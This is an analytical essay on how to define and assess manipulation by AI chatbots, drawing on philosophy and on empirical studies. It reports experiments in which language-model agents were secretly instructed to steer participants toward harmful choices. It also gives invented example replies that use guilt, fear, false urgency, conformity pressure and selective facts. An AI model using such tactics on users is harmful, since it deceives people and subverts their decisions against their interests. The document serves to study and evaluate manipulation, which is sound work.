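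Applying the definition also requires a line between awareness and unawareness, although the definition makes covertness a matter of degree. A customer may half suspect that the shortage is false. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one threshold of unawareness fits all contexts. They list things a person might not know about an AI system, including how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it and that it is operating at all, and leave open which of these matter. An assessor could avoid drawing a line by reporting what share of users knew about the influence, the tactic and the goal. This would measure how covert the influence was, but not how many users the system had manipulated.

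### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, but her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Janice may understand exactly what he is doing, and Klenk adds that she would probably react the same way even if he admitted it.

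Another example involves Zaire, an expert in online advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the companies want her money, and she does her best to ignore the advertisements. Even so, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. This is hard to describe as a failed attempt to hide the strategy from her. Klenk finds the case especially troubling because the advertisements work even though she knows about them.

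Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that Janice and Zaire have simply responded to bad reasons, and that "manipulation" is the wrong word. Klenk therefore also gives an argument that doesn't rely on examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt that the target sees through isn't manipulation. Whether the car salesman who mentions a buyer's envious colleagues has manipulated her would then depend on whether she notices what he is up to, even though his behaviour is the same in both cases. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend too much on luck. He also worries that it would make victims seem partly to blame for not noticing, and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

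Part of this disagreement is about whether "manipulation" refers to what the manipulator does or to what happens to the target. Susser and colleagues can call the salesman manipulative for trying, and still deny that he manipulated a buyer who saw through him. But if two customers receive the same false claim about warranties and only one believes it, an assessor who requires hiddenness would count one message and not the other. Asking whether a tactic depends on concealment avoids this problem, since it concerns how the message generally works. It doesn't help with Janice's case, because her father's guilt trip works in the open.

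Hiddenness isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation without the patient noticing, but who isn't manipulating anyone. Susser and colleagues can easily explain this case, since the nurse isn't exploiting a weakness in the patient's decision-making. The alphabetical list of hotels is a harder case for an intent-free version of their view, because the list does affect a decision through a bias.

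*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), citing Klenk, treats covertness as a common or particularly noticeable aspect of manipulation, but not as a necessary or sufficient condition. An assessor who adopted this view would treat a hidden tactic as evidence of manipulation and would still count an open guilt trip as manipulation. The assessor would then need another criterion to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Klenk uses indifference to reasons, and accepts that coercion may turn out to be a kind of manipulation.

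### Finding out what people noticed

Covertness is difficult to measure, even when it is treated only as evidence of manipulation. The simplest method is to ask people whether they noticed the system influencing them. But Carroll and colleagues warn that people may say yes because survey participants tend to agree with what a question suggests. Asking the same question about a neutral system would give a baseline. If 30% of people reported influence from a neutral chatbot and 45% from a manipulative one, the assessor could attribute only the extra 15 percentage points to the manipulation.

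People can also be wrong about what influenced them. A customer might say he noticed the chatbot's flattery, when in fact its false claim of a shortage changed his mind. Often nobody can correct him because, as Carroll and colleagues note, even designers don't fully understand what their models do. A system might use a tactic its developers haven't recognised.

Researchers could instead measure how well people understand a system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as a proxy, arguing that covert action is less likely to succeed against someone who knows how the system works. This proxy is rough. Few pupils could explain how a tutoring program picks their exercises, but that doesn't make the program manipulative. Zaire understood targeted advertising better than most people, yet it still affected her.

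### An experiment with hidden objectives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when people don't know an adviser's goal. They randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional scenarios and to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. In a typical financial scenario, the participant chose a fitness tracker for someone with a fixed budget. One option suited that person, and the other three were harmful in different ways. One, for example, was a cheap device with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

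The neutral agent had instructions to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for success. A third agent had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the agent that also had the list, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, the paper reports 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but either is well below 60%.

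Most participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful, with shares between 75.6% and 86.8%. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask whether the agents had ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned signs of influence in their written comments:

| Agent | Mentioned influence, financial scenarios | Mentioned influence, emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 8.1% |
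| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Nobody had asked these participants a leading question, so they weren't just agreeing with one. Others may have noticed something and not mentioned it, so the figures probably understate awareness. The differences in the emotional scenarios were small enough to be due to chance.

In the financial scenarios, participants mentioned influence about twice as often when the agent had the list of tactics, but that agent was roughly as effective as the other manipulative one. This might suggest that noticing an influence gives little protection, though each group had only about 39 people, and those who noticed may not have been those who switched. Sabour and colleagues kept the objective secret until the end of the study, so they didn't test whether disclosing it would have helped.

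### An experiment that exposed the tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of disclosing manipulation to users. Their 488 participants asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money, and sent it at least seven messages. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to push a harmful belief, for example by steering people towards risky financial decisions. An interface called DISARM disclosed the manipulation to 238 participants. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned them that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and the hidden incentive it might serve.

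Participants rated how true the harmful belief was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved towards the agent's goal by an average of 15.30 points among participants who saw no disclosures, and by 3.30 points among those who did. Disclosure reduced the influence by 78% but didn't clearly eliminate it. Some of the remaining shift may have come from the first three replies, before any warning appeared. An honest conversation about the same topic might also have moved ratings a little, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

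The result fits the idea that the agent's influence depended on concealment, but a warning that a chatbot could be manipulative may also make people distrust whatever it tells them. Researchers could test this by putting the same warning on an honest adviser. If its advice lost just as much influence, the agent's loss of influence wouldn't show that its tactics had worked by being hidden. Smith and colleagues also disclosed the influence, the tactics and the goal together, so they can't tell which of these mattered most.

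Participants who saw the disclosures rated their trust in the agent's intentions at 3.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.02 in the other group. Their intention to follow its advice fell less. Many still cooperated with the agent, and 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of messages. An assessor who looked for objections in transcripts would therefore underestimate how many people knew about the influence.

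DISARM could name the tactics reliably only because the agent wrote a plan before each reply, stating which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface read this plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored no higher than 0.11 against their labels. Outside assessors with only a transcript would face the same difficulty, and a commercial chatbot is unlikely to give them a plan that lists its tactics.

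## Definitions based on bypassing rational agency

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, meaning that it goes around or impairs their weighing of reasons. This definition does not depend on whether the person notices the influence, because an open guilt trip can stop someone from weighing their reasons properly, just as a hidden trick can.

### Wood's account

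In his chapter *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation* (2014), the philosopher Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts rational decision-making. An influence circumvents someone's decision-making if they never get to assess it. It subverts their decision-making if they deliberate but the influence makes the deliberation go wrong.

This account concerns an effect on the target, so nobody has to have planned the effect. Wood accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also explores links between manipulation and Marxist ideas of ideology and false consciousness, on which workers hold beliefs that help their employers exploit them. Nobody has to have designed those beliefs. A chatbot without intentions is an easier case, because the influence at least comes from a particular system.

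Wood also opposes defining manipulation as wrongful influence. He thinks that moral arguments should start from objective facts, and that words like "manipulation" should refer to such facts. This suits assessors, who can report how a chatbot affects people's reasoning and let others decide whether that is justified.

Wood's account doesn't by itself exclude accidents, such as the streak of mud that someone mistakes for a crack, so Pepp and colleagues would combine an account like his with the explanation condition.

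### How literally to take "bypassing"

If bypassing means that reasoning plays no part, the clearest examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice supposedly makes people want a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people greatly exaggerate how well these methods work. This reading of bypassing also excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, since their targets usually think about what to do.

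A looser reading is too broad because it covers every influence other than rational argument. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone took her toy appeals to feelings more than facts, but few people would call this manipulation. Counting emotion as part of reasoning could exclude this case, but the definition would then have to distinguish emotional appeals that engage people's reason from those that impair it, which is close to the question it was supposed to answer.

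Massimo Renzo avoids the problem by arguing that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, turning it against them rather than bypassing it. The customer who buys a warranty because he believes only three are left is reasoning sensibly from a false premise. But Renzo's approach needs an account of which reasons matter, because what is in someone's interest, what is morally right and what seems reasonable given their beliefs can all differ.

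### Noggle's faulty mental states

Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), gives a more specific account of how reasoning goes wrong. He compares manipulating someone to adjusting "psychological levers", which are the person's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal, and a manipulative action is an attempt to make someone fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Noggle's examples include Iago, who makes Othello suspect his wife, and a car advertisement that leads a viewer to think the car will bring him youth and sex appeal.

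The word "attempt" makes the definition depend on intent. So does Noggle's standard for what is faulty, because he judges a mental state by the manipulator's ideals rather than by the facts. Suppose a man believes that a harmless phone mast will kill his neighbours, and he terrifies them into moving house. Their fear is appropriate by his own standard, so on Noggle's account he hasn't manipulated them. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, by which the fear is faulty. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

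The manipulator's standard would require an assessor to find out what a model believes, so an intent-free definition needs the objective standard. It also has to replace "attempt", perhaps with the explanation condition. Without that condition, the patient who believes in an invented side effect would count as manipulated simply because his belief is false.

### Three ways to impair a choice

A chatbot can go around a customer's reasoning, feed it bad inputs or put it under pressure.

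A phone company's chatbot might bypass a customer's rational agency by using a decoy. It offers one plan with 5 gigabytes of data for £10 and another with 50 gigabytes for £20, then adds a third with 20 gigabytes for £20. Nobody has any reason to choose the third plan, but it can make the 50-gigabyte plan look like a bargain. A customer who picks the 50-gigabyte plan may believe he considered only his own needs.

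The invented shortage of warranties is a bad input. The customer deliberates, but he starts from a false belief.

A chatbot can pressure a user without saying anything false. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to cancel her magazine subscription, and it asks whether she is sure. She says yes, but it asks again, and after the eighth time she gives up. She knows what the chatbot is doing and still doesn't think the magazine is worth the money. She gives up because the chatbot has made cancelling tiresome.

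One message can work in more than one way. The companion chatbot's line about being lonely all night may both give the woman a false belief about software and pressure her.

Bypassing reasoning is the hardest of these to avoid, because every choice has to be presented in some way. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, so defenders of such influences ask what is wrong with picking the more helpful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on a packed train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle Jones to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

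Jones's shove is deliberate, but a chatbot's wording may not be. An assessor can still ask whether the chatbot uses that wording because of its effect on patients. This is probably the case if a hospital's chatbot quotes survival rates for the operations that earn the most and death rates for the rest.

### From the definition to mechanisms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapt these ideas to the text that AI models write. They call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

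- it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a behaviour, belief or preference;
- it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to undermine people's autonomy in making decisions, or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but it works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For instance, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and also shame a client about his body.

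They quote the definition by Susser and colleagues, which includes the words "intentionally and covertly", but they use neither word in their own. Their definition doesn't rely on intent, because it depends only on what an output is likely to do. An output can therefore be manipulative even if it fails, so the message to the pensioner counts even if she deletes it. The message is also within their scope even though she isn't the one using the model, because they include text that a user could send word for word to persuade someone else. They exclude general information about how to manipulate people.

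The invented side effect also seems to meet all three conditions, because it misrepresents information, is likely to change what the patient does, and makes his decision worse. An assessor who wants to separate errors from manipulation would have to add the explanation condition here too.

El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics and described six mechanisms by which models persuade. Each mechanism has features that an assessor can look for in a model's output. They also ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to harm a person's decision-making, whatever that person decides.

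| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, fearmongering | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, selective facts | Intermediate |
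| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their mood | Lower |

Personalisation comes last in the ranking because it can help people to reason. A chatbot that recommends the train might give each traveller a reason that matters to them, such as speed for someone in a hurry or carbon emissions for someone who worries about the climate. But personalisation can also make other mechanisms more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people. El-Sayed and colleagues say their ranking is not an exact science.

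### The eight cues

A manipulative cue is an observable tactic in a model's output that assessors take as a sign of manipulation. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a team at Google DeepMind consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The team selected the eight cues from this taxonomy that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. The definitions below are condensed, and the examples are invented.

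| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have done wrong or harmed others, or would do so by not acting | "After all she's done for you, you won't spend £20 on your mother?" |
| Appeal to fear | Stirs up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | "Without this alarm, burglars will get in sooner or later." |
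| Othering and maligning | Divides people into an in-group and an out-group and attributes bad qualities to the out-group, or blames it unfairly | "People who oppose this law don't care about children." |
| Inducing doubt in one's environment | Makes someone less sure of information from people around them or from institutions such as the news media | "Your doctor only tells you what she's paid to say." |
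| Inducing doubt in one's perception | Questions someone's viewpoint, abilities or memory | "You never told me that. You're getting confused again." |
| False promises | Tempts someone with a reward that is very unlikely and that the model can't guarantee | "Follow this plan and you'll double your money by summer." |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society | "All your neighbours have signed." |
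| False urgency or scarcity | Presses someone to decide by stressing a time limit or creating a sense of scarcity | "There are two places left, so decide now." |

Some of these definitions require a fault of the kind Noggle describes. For example, the fear has to be excessive and the promised reward unlikely. Others have no such requirement, so read literally, they cover replies that cause justified guilt or doubt. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should apologise for reading his daughter's diary, and it replies that he betrayed her trust. The reply may make him feel guilty, but with good reason. Similarly, a chatbot that warns someone about a fraudulent investment website induces justified doubt about a source of information. An objective standard like Hanna's would exclude both replies, because the guilt and the doubt suit the situation.

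Even experts can disagree about whether a reply contains a cue. The DeepMind team used a language model to judge replies, and its accuracy was 0.948 on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, which was drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and included many borderline cases, its accuracy measured against two human labellers was 0.573. Experts also labelled a small sample of the harder replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 1 would be perfect, and their agreement with non-experts was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

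### Labelling a reply

Suppose a woman pays £30 a month for a gym. She tells its chatbot that she wants to leave because she rarely goes, the price is too high, and a friend says that running in the park would do her just as much good. The chatbot replies:

> Our off-peak membership costs £12 a month. Everyone else in your Tuesday class has renewed. Your children are so proud of you for getting fit, and you'd be letting them down. Your friend only recommends running because she couldn't stick to the gym herself. The off-peak price ends tonight.

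In fact, the gym offers this price all year round.

The first sentence is ordinary persuasion. It is true, she can check it, and it responds to her complaint about the price. The chatbot may well have said it to keep her as a member, but the sentence gives her something relevant to consider.

The second sentence applies social conformity pressure, because her classmates' renewals are very weak evidence of whether she will use the gym. The third appeals to guilt. The fourth induces doubt in her environment by attacking the friend's motives. The chatbot could have disagreed with the friend just as much through ordinary persuasion, by saying that running does less for the arms and back than lifting weights.

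The last sentence creates false urgency. If the price really ended that night, the same words would be useful information, so an assessor needs the gym's price list as well as the transcript.

The DeepMind team's main measure is the share of replies that contain at least one cue. By that measure, this reply would count the same as one that contained only the false deadline.

### Fear that fits the danger

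The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses graphic cigarette warnings as an objection to the broad reading of "bypassing reason". Photographs of diseased lungs influence people without giving them an argument, and many smokers already know the facts. But these warnings don't seem obviously manipulative, even when they provide no new information.

Noggle's account deals with the objection fairly well if we judge the fear by the facts. Smoking is very dangerous, so fear of it suits the situation. A smoker who knows the risk but never thinks about it is also paying too little attention to something important, and the photograph may correct this. If the photograph instead showed a disease that hardly any smokers get, their fear would be out of proportion, and the picture would meet the cue's definition of an appeal to fear.

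But it is hard to judge how much fear is in proportion to a risk. Researchers can estimate how many smokers will die of smoking, but that figure doesn't establish how frightened a smoker should be. When people disagree about the danger itself, as they do over many public policies, they will also disagree about whether a chatbot has exaggerated it. An assessor can label appeals to fear more confidently when there is good evidence about the risk.

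### Fiction

A novelist who makes readers cry over an imaginary child is playing on their emotions, but the readers know the child doesn't exist, and grief is a fitting response to the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong at all, and neither is misdirection in games. That leaves open whether these practices are harmless manipulation or not manipulation.

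Assessors face the more practical problem of distinguishing manipulation of the user from manipulation between fictional characters. If a user asks a model for a scene in which a villain makes his sister feel guilty, the scene will contain an appeal to guilt, but it will be aimed at the sister rather than the user. An automated judge that looked only for guilt-inducing sentences would still count it as manipulation.

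The companion chatbot is a harder case, because it plays a fictional friend but talks to a real person. The woman may enjoy the pretence and know that the software isn't lonely. But the line about loneliness still affects when she goes to bed, so the fictional setting doesn't excuse the line the way it excuses the villain's speech.

### True facts and false impressions

Suppose a chatbot recommends an investment fund by truthfully saying that it rose in seven of the past ten years. But the fund gained 5% in each of those seven years and lost 25% in each of the other three, so £1,000 invested at the start would have fallen to about £594.

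The recommendation contains none of the eight cues. It makes no promises and doesn't use urgency or fear. But a customer who concludes that the fund made money over the decade has a false belief, and the chatbot has directed his attention to the number of good years when he should be looking at the total return. Noggle's account, combined with an objective standard, therefore covers this case. So does the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, who include selective facts as a way to alter a choice environment.

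Adding selective use of facts as a ninth cue would be difficult, because every short answer leaves something out. A judge would have to know which missing facts would have changed the customer's mind. The DeepMind experiments show how easily one-sidedness can fall outside the list. The comparison group read cards selected to favour one option instead of talking to a model. In the financial experiment, they saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

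### Whether consent changes the verdict

A smoker who asks a model to frighten him into quitting has consented to an appeal to his emotions. Similarly, El-Sayed and colleagues mention that many consumers willingly use persuasive services for education or weight management.

Consent doesn't by itself change how an influence works. If the smoker chose, for good reasons, to see a hypnotist who really could remove his cravings, the hypnosis would still bypass his reasoning. An objective standard would judge the model's account of a death from emphysema by whether the smoker's fear fits the danger. If the account is accurate, the fear probably does fit, and the standard would class the reply as legitimate persuasion even without his consent.

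Suppose the model also tells him, falsely, that he will be dead by Christmas. He asked it to frighten him, but he probably didn't agree to be misled about his own health. Even if he had told the model to lie, the lie would work only by giving him a false belief, which is still a bad input by the same objective standard. His consent would therefore affect whether the manipulation was wrong, but not whether it took place.

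The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems justified on balance, and it supports a choice she made for herself, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulating her. Similarly, the model could have frightened the smoker with the truth.

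An assessor could record consent separately from the cues, but the consent must come from the target. In the instructed scam, the user asks for a frightening message, but the pensioner it targets has not agreed to it.

### One test or a list

Bypassing a person's reasoning, feeding it bad inputs and putting it under pressure are rather different, and philosophers disagree about whether one definition can cover all three. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's 1996 account as the most influential, but that account has difficulty covering pressure. For example, the woman who keeps her magazine has no false belief, and her irritation with the chatbot is entirely appropriate.

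Noggle later proposed the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty mental state in cases of trickery, and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) in cases of pressure. This fits the woman with the magazine, and also the woman who stays up with her chatbot although she thinks she should be asleep. It fits less well with the patient who takes a drug so as not to upset his doctor, since he may be acting on his judgement that a good relationship with her is worth it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it an open question whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

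Other definitions list several conditions, any one of which is enough. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and the definition by Kenton and colleagues also lists alternative causes. Others deny that any set of conditions will do. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through, and that there is no sharp boundary. This may well be true of the ordinary concept, but an assessor counting cases needs a boundary.

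Klenk criticises "laundry list" theories in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024). His practical objection is that the listed items can give designers conflicting goals. If both covertness and harm are signs of manipulation, for instance, making a system more transparent could conflict with preventing harm. His theoretical objection is that a list doesn't explain what its items have in common. Two cases might both count as manipulation without sharing any feature, which would leave it unclear why they deserve the same moral response or legal penalty.

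The practical objection is the weaker one, because designers who care about both transparency and harm will have to balance them whichever definition of manipulation they use. A single definition would only rename one of these concerns.

Treating the list as evidence for something else can answer the theoretical objection. Doctors diagnose an infection from a cough and a fever, which have little in common except their cause. In the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, the common element is that an output must be likely to undermine people's decision-making. An assessor can then look for that effect in appeals to guilt and false deadlines, and disregard a cue that doesn't have it, such as the warning about a fraudulent website. But assessors who count cues without checking for the effect are using the list as their definition, so Klenk's objection still applies to them.

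## Definitions based on harm and on what the target would endorse

An assessor can also judge an influence by whether it harms the target. Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, combines this idea with Noggle's account of faulty mental states. It defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them. The person must also fall short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or probably is in the case at hand.

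This definition doesn't mention an attempt, so it can apply to a model without intentions. When the shop's chatbot invents a shortage of warranties, the customer acquires a false belief, and acting on such beliefs typically costs people money. Because of the word "typically", the definition covers the lie even if the customer's laptop breaks a week later. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a nervous speaker his talk is better than it is, if false confidence usually helps people speak well.

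In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a chapter of his collection with Jongepier, Klenk objects that manipulation can serve the interests and even the aims of the person manipulated. In his example, a nudge (a small change in how someone presents a choice) keeps a man who wants to live carbon-neutrally from booking a transatlantic flight. Barnhill can answer that one helpful nudge doesn't show what such nudges typically do. But she would then have to deny that a tactic is manipulative whenever it helps most of the people who encounter it, however underhand it is.

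### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* avoids this problem by separating two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and the DeepMind team holds that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the target's new belief or choice. It occurs only if the influence works and the change goes against the target's self-interest. The team cites Barnhill for the self-interest condition.

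Outcome harm can also follow from honest persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone whom good arguments persuade to give a child a nutritious meal, when nobody could have known that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Conversely, if the pensioner reads the message about thieves, panics for a minute and then phones her bank, the message has interfered with her reasoning but she keeps her savings. If she deletes the message unread, it is less clear what process harm she suffers. The DeepMind team measures process harm by how often a model uses manipulative cues, and that frequency is the same whether or not she reads the message.

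The team thinks that tests before release need to include process harm, because at that stage a model's behaviour is what testers can observe most reliably. Its threshold for outcomes is lower than the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act, partly because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers and partly because small harms to many people may add up.

Its proxy for outcome harm is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after they talk to the model. The team calls this *persuasive* efficacy, since honest arguments change minds too. A customer who buys a warranty after a chat has changed his behaviour, but to decide whether he is worse off, an assessor has to specify what to compare his situation with.

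### Worse off than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical view that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To work out what would have happened without it, they substitute a *default action*, which the person assessing the harm has to specify. If U is how well off she is and U* is how well off she would have been after the default action, the harm is the expected value of max(0, U* − U), given what actually happened. Cases in which she gained count as zero harm and go into a separate total for benefit.

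They treat harm and benefit separately because averages can hide harm. Suppose a disease kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

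With either treatment, 30 more patients survive than with none, but the second treatment kills 10 people who would otherwise have lived. Survival rates alone can't show this, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. Working out the harm requires a causal model of how the treatment acts.

Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on the default action it is compared with. If a doctor who should have given the first treatment does nothing and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with giving that treatment, so she may have harmed him. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the natural default is also to do nothing, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues regard this dependence as an advantage. They think that asking whether an action was harmful is as ambiguous as asking whether a treatment is effective, unless the question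 specifies a comparison.

A rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Richens and colleagues are wary of such thresholds. A thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed her, even though keeping the other half is still a good outcome. An assessor would also still have to choose the threshold.

The choice of default can reverse the result for the shop's chatbot. Suppose a customer pays £60 for a warranty that turns out to be useless to him. If he would have bought nothing without the chatbot, the chatbot cost him £60. But if the shop would otherwise have employed a salesman who sold him an equally useless £90 warranty, the chatbot saved him £30. If the default is instead an honest version of the chatbot, and that version would have talked him out of buying, the loss is £60 again.

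### Natural shifts

Comparisons are harder still when a system changes what people want, because people with the new preferences may approve of the result. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider two baselines for recommenders. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude, since people's tastes change anyway and a system that froze them would be no improvement. The other is what they call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see all the content and choose freely among it. No such person exists, so they approximate the changes by simulating a user who receives random recommendations.

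They then judge a recommender by how much users would have liked its content if their preferences had followed the baseline. In 1,000 simulation runs, they compared a system trained only for long-term engagement with one also rewarded for scoring well against both baselines.

| Engagement, judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with baselines |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
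| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural shifts | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first system looked better when judged by the preferences it had produced, but by either baseline it was showing people things they would not have wanted. The simulation was designed to reward steering users, and real users' preferences are more complicated, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much steering occurs on real platforms. The results do show that the choice of baseline can determine which system is rated better.

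Choosing the baseline is partly a value judgement. In their later paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues ask what an assessor should conclude if people's natural shifts would make them more polarised, or move them to the left or right. They also note that "no recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Even random posts aren't neutral. If most of what people upload is angry, a random feed will be mostly angry too, and a recommender that showed calmer posts would count as departing from the natural baseline.

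Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users instead. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. This takes users' own values into account, though a platform that profits from their time has a reason to ignore their answers. The platform's influence could also have caused the users' later approval.

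### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also relies on people's own judgement, but under better conditions than they usually have. He wants a definition to meet three requirements:

- It should cover more than false statements. A politician who says that some people may pay more tax, when he knows that everyone will, misleads voters with a truth.
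- It should not depend on the mental states of the AI system, or of any person who made or prompted it. Tarsney's main reason is that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.
- It should be subjective, meaning that the standard is what the target would endorse and not what is true or good for her.

Tarsney defines an AI statement as manipulative, with respect to a particular choice, if it tends to move the behaviour of the person it addresses "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been shown all the available information that bears on the choice and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means available to humanity, for example on the public internet. A "statement" can be a sentence or a long text.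 Tarsney defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of behaviour.

The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person understands the information or reasons well about it. This lets researchers put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they decide, without first working out what a perfectly rational person would do.

The target "endorses" what her fully informed self would consider appropriate for her as she actually is, which can differ from what her fully informed self would do. For example, someone who already knew everything about a warranty would have no reason to read its terms, but she could still advise her uninformed self to read them before buying. A chatbot that gives this advice is not manipulating her.

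Tarsney judges whether a statement moves someone "further away" by comparison with what she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would regard as worse from the semi-ideal standpoint. Like Klenk, he doesn't require manipulation to be covert. Nor does he ask whether a statement bypasses deliberation. Someone might follow a trustworthy system's advice without thinking and end up with a choice she would endorse.

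### Why the standard is strict

Much ordinary salesmanship would fail this test. A car maker may advertise one safety award without mentioning that a competitor has won a more credible one, and few people would call that manipulation. Tarsney accepts that his definition is broader than ordinary usage, because he thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do.

Tarsney argues that people can tolerate mild deception from each other because they expect it and because speakers and listeners are roughly equal in ability. It is much harder to take someone's life savings with selected truths than with outright lies. AI systems could weaken both protections. They can write a different message for each of millions of people, and may learn to mislead very effectively without breaking human standards of honesty. People may also come to trust AI systems blindly. Tarsney says he relies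 on navigation apps so completely that an app could easily route him past particular billboards. Competition might not correct this, since a political party could gain a large advantage just by getting a better model a few months before its rivals.

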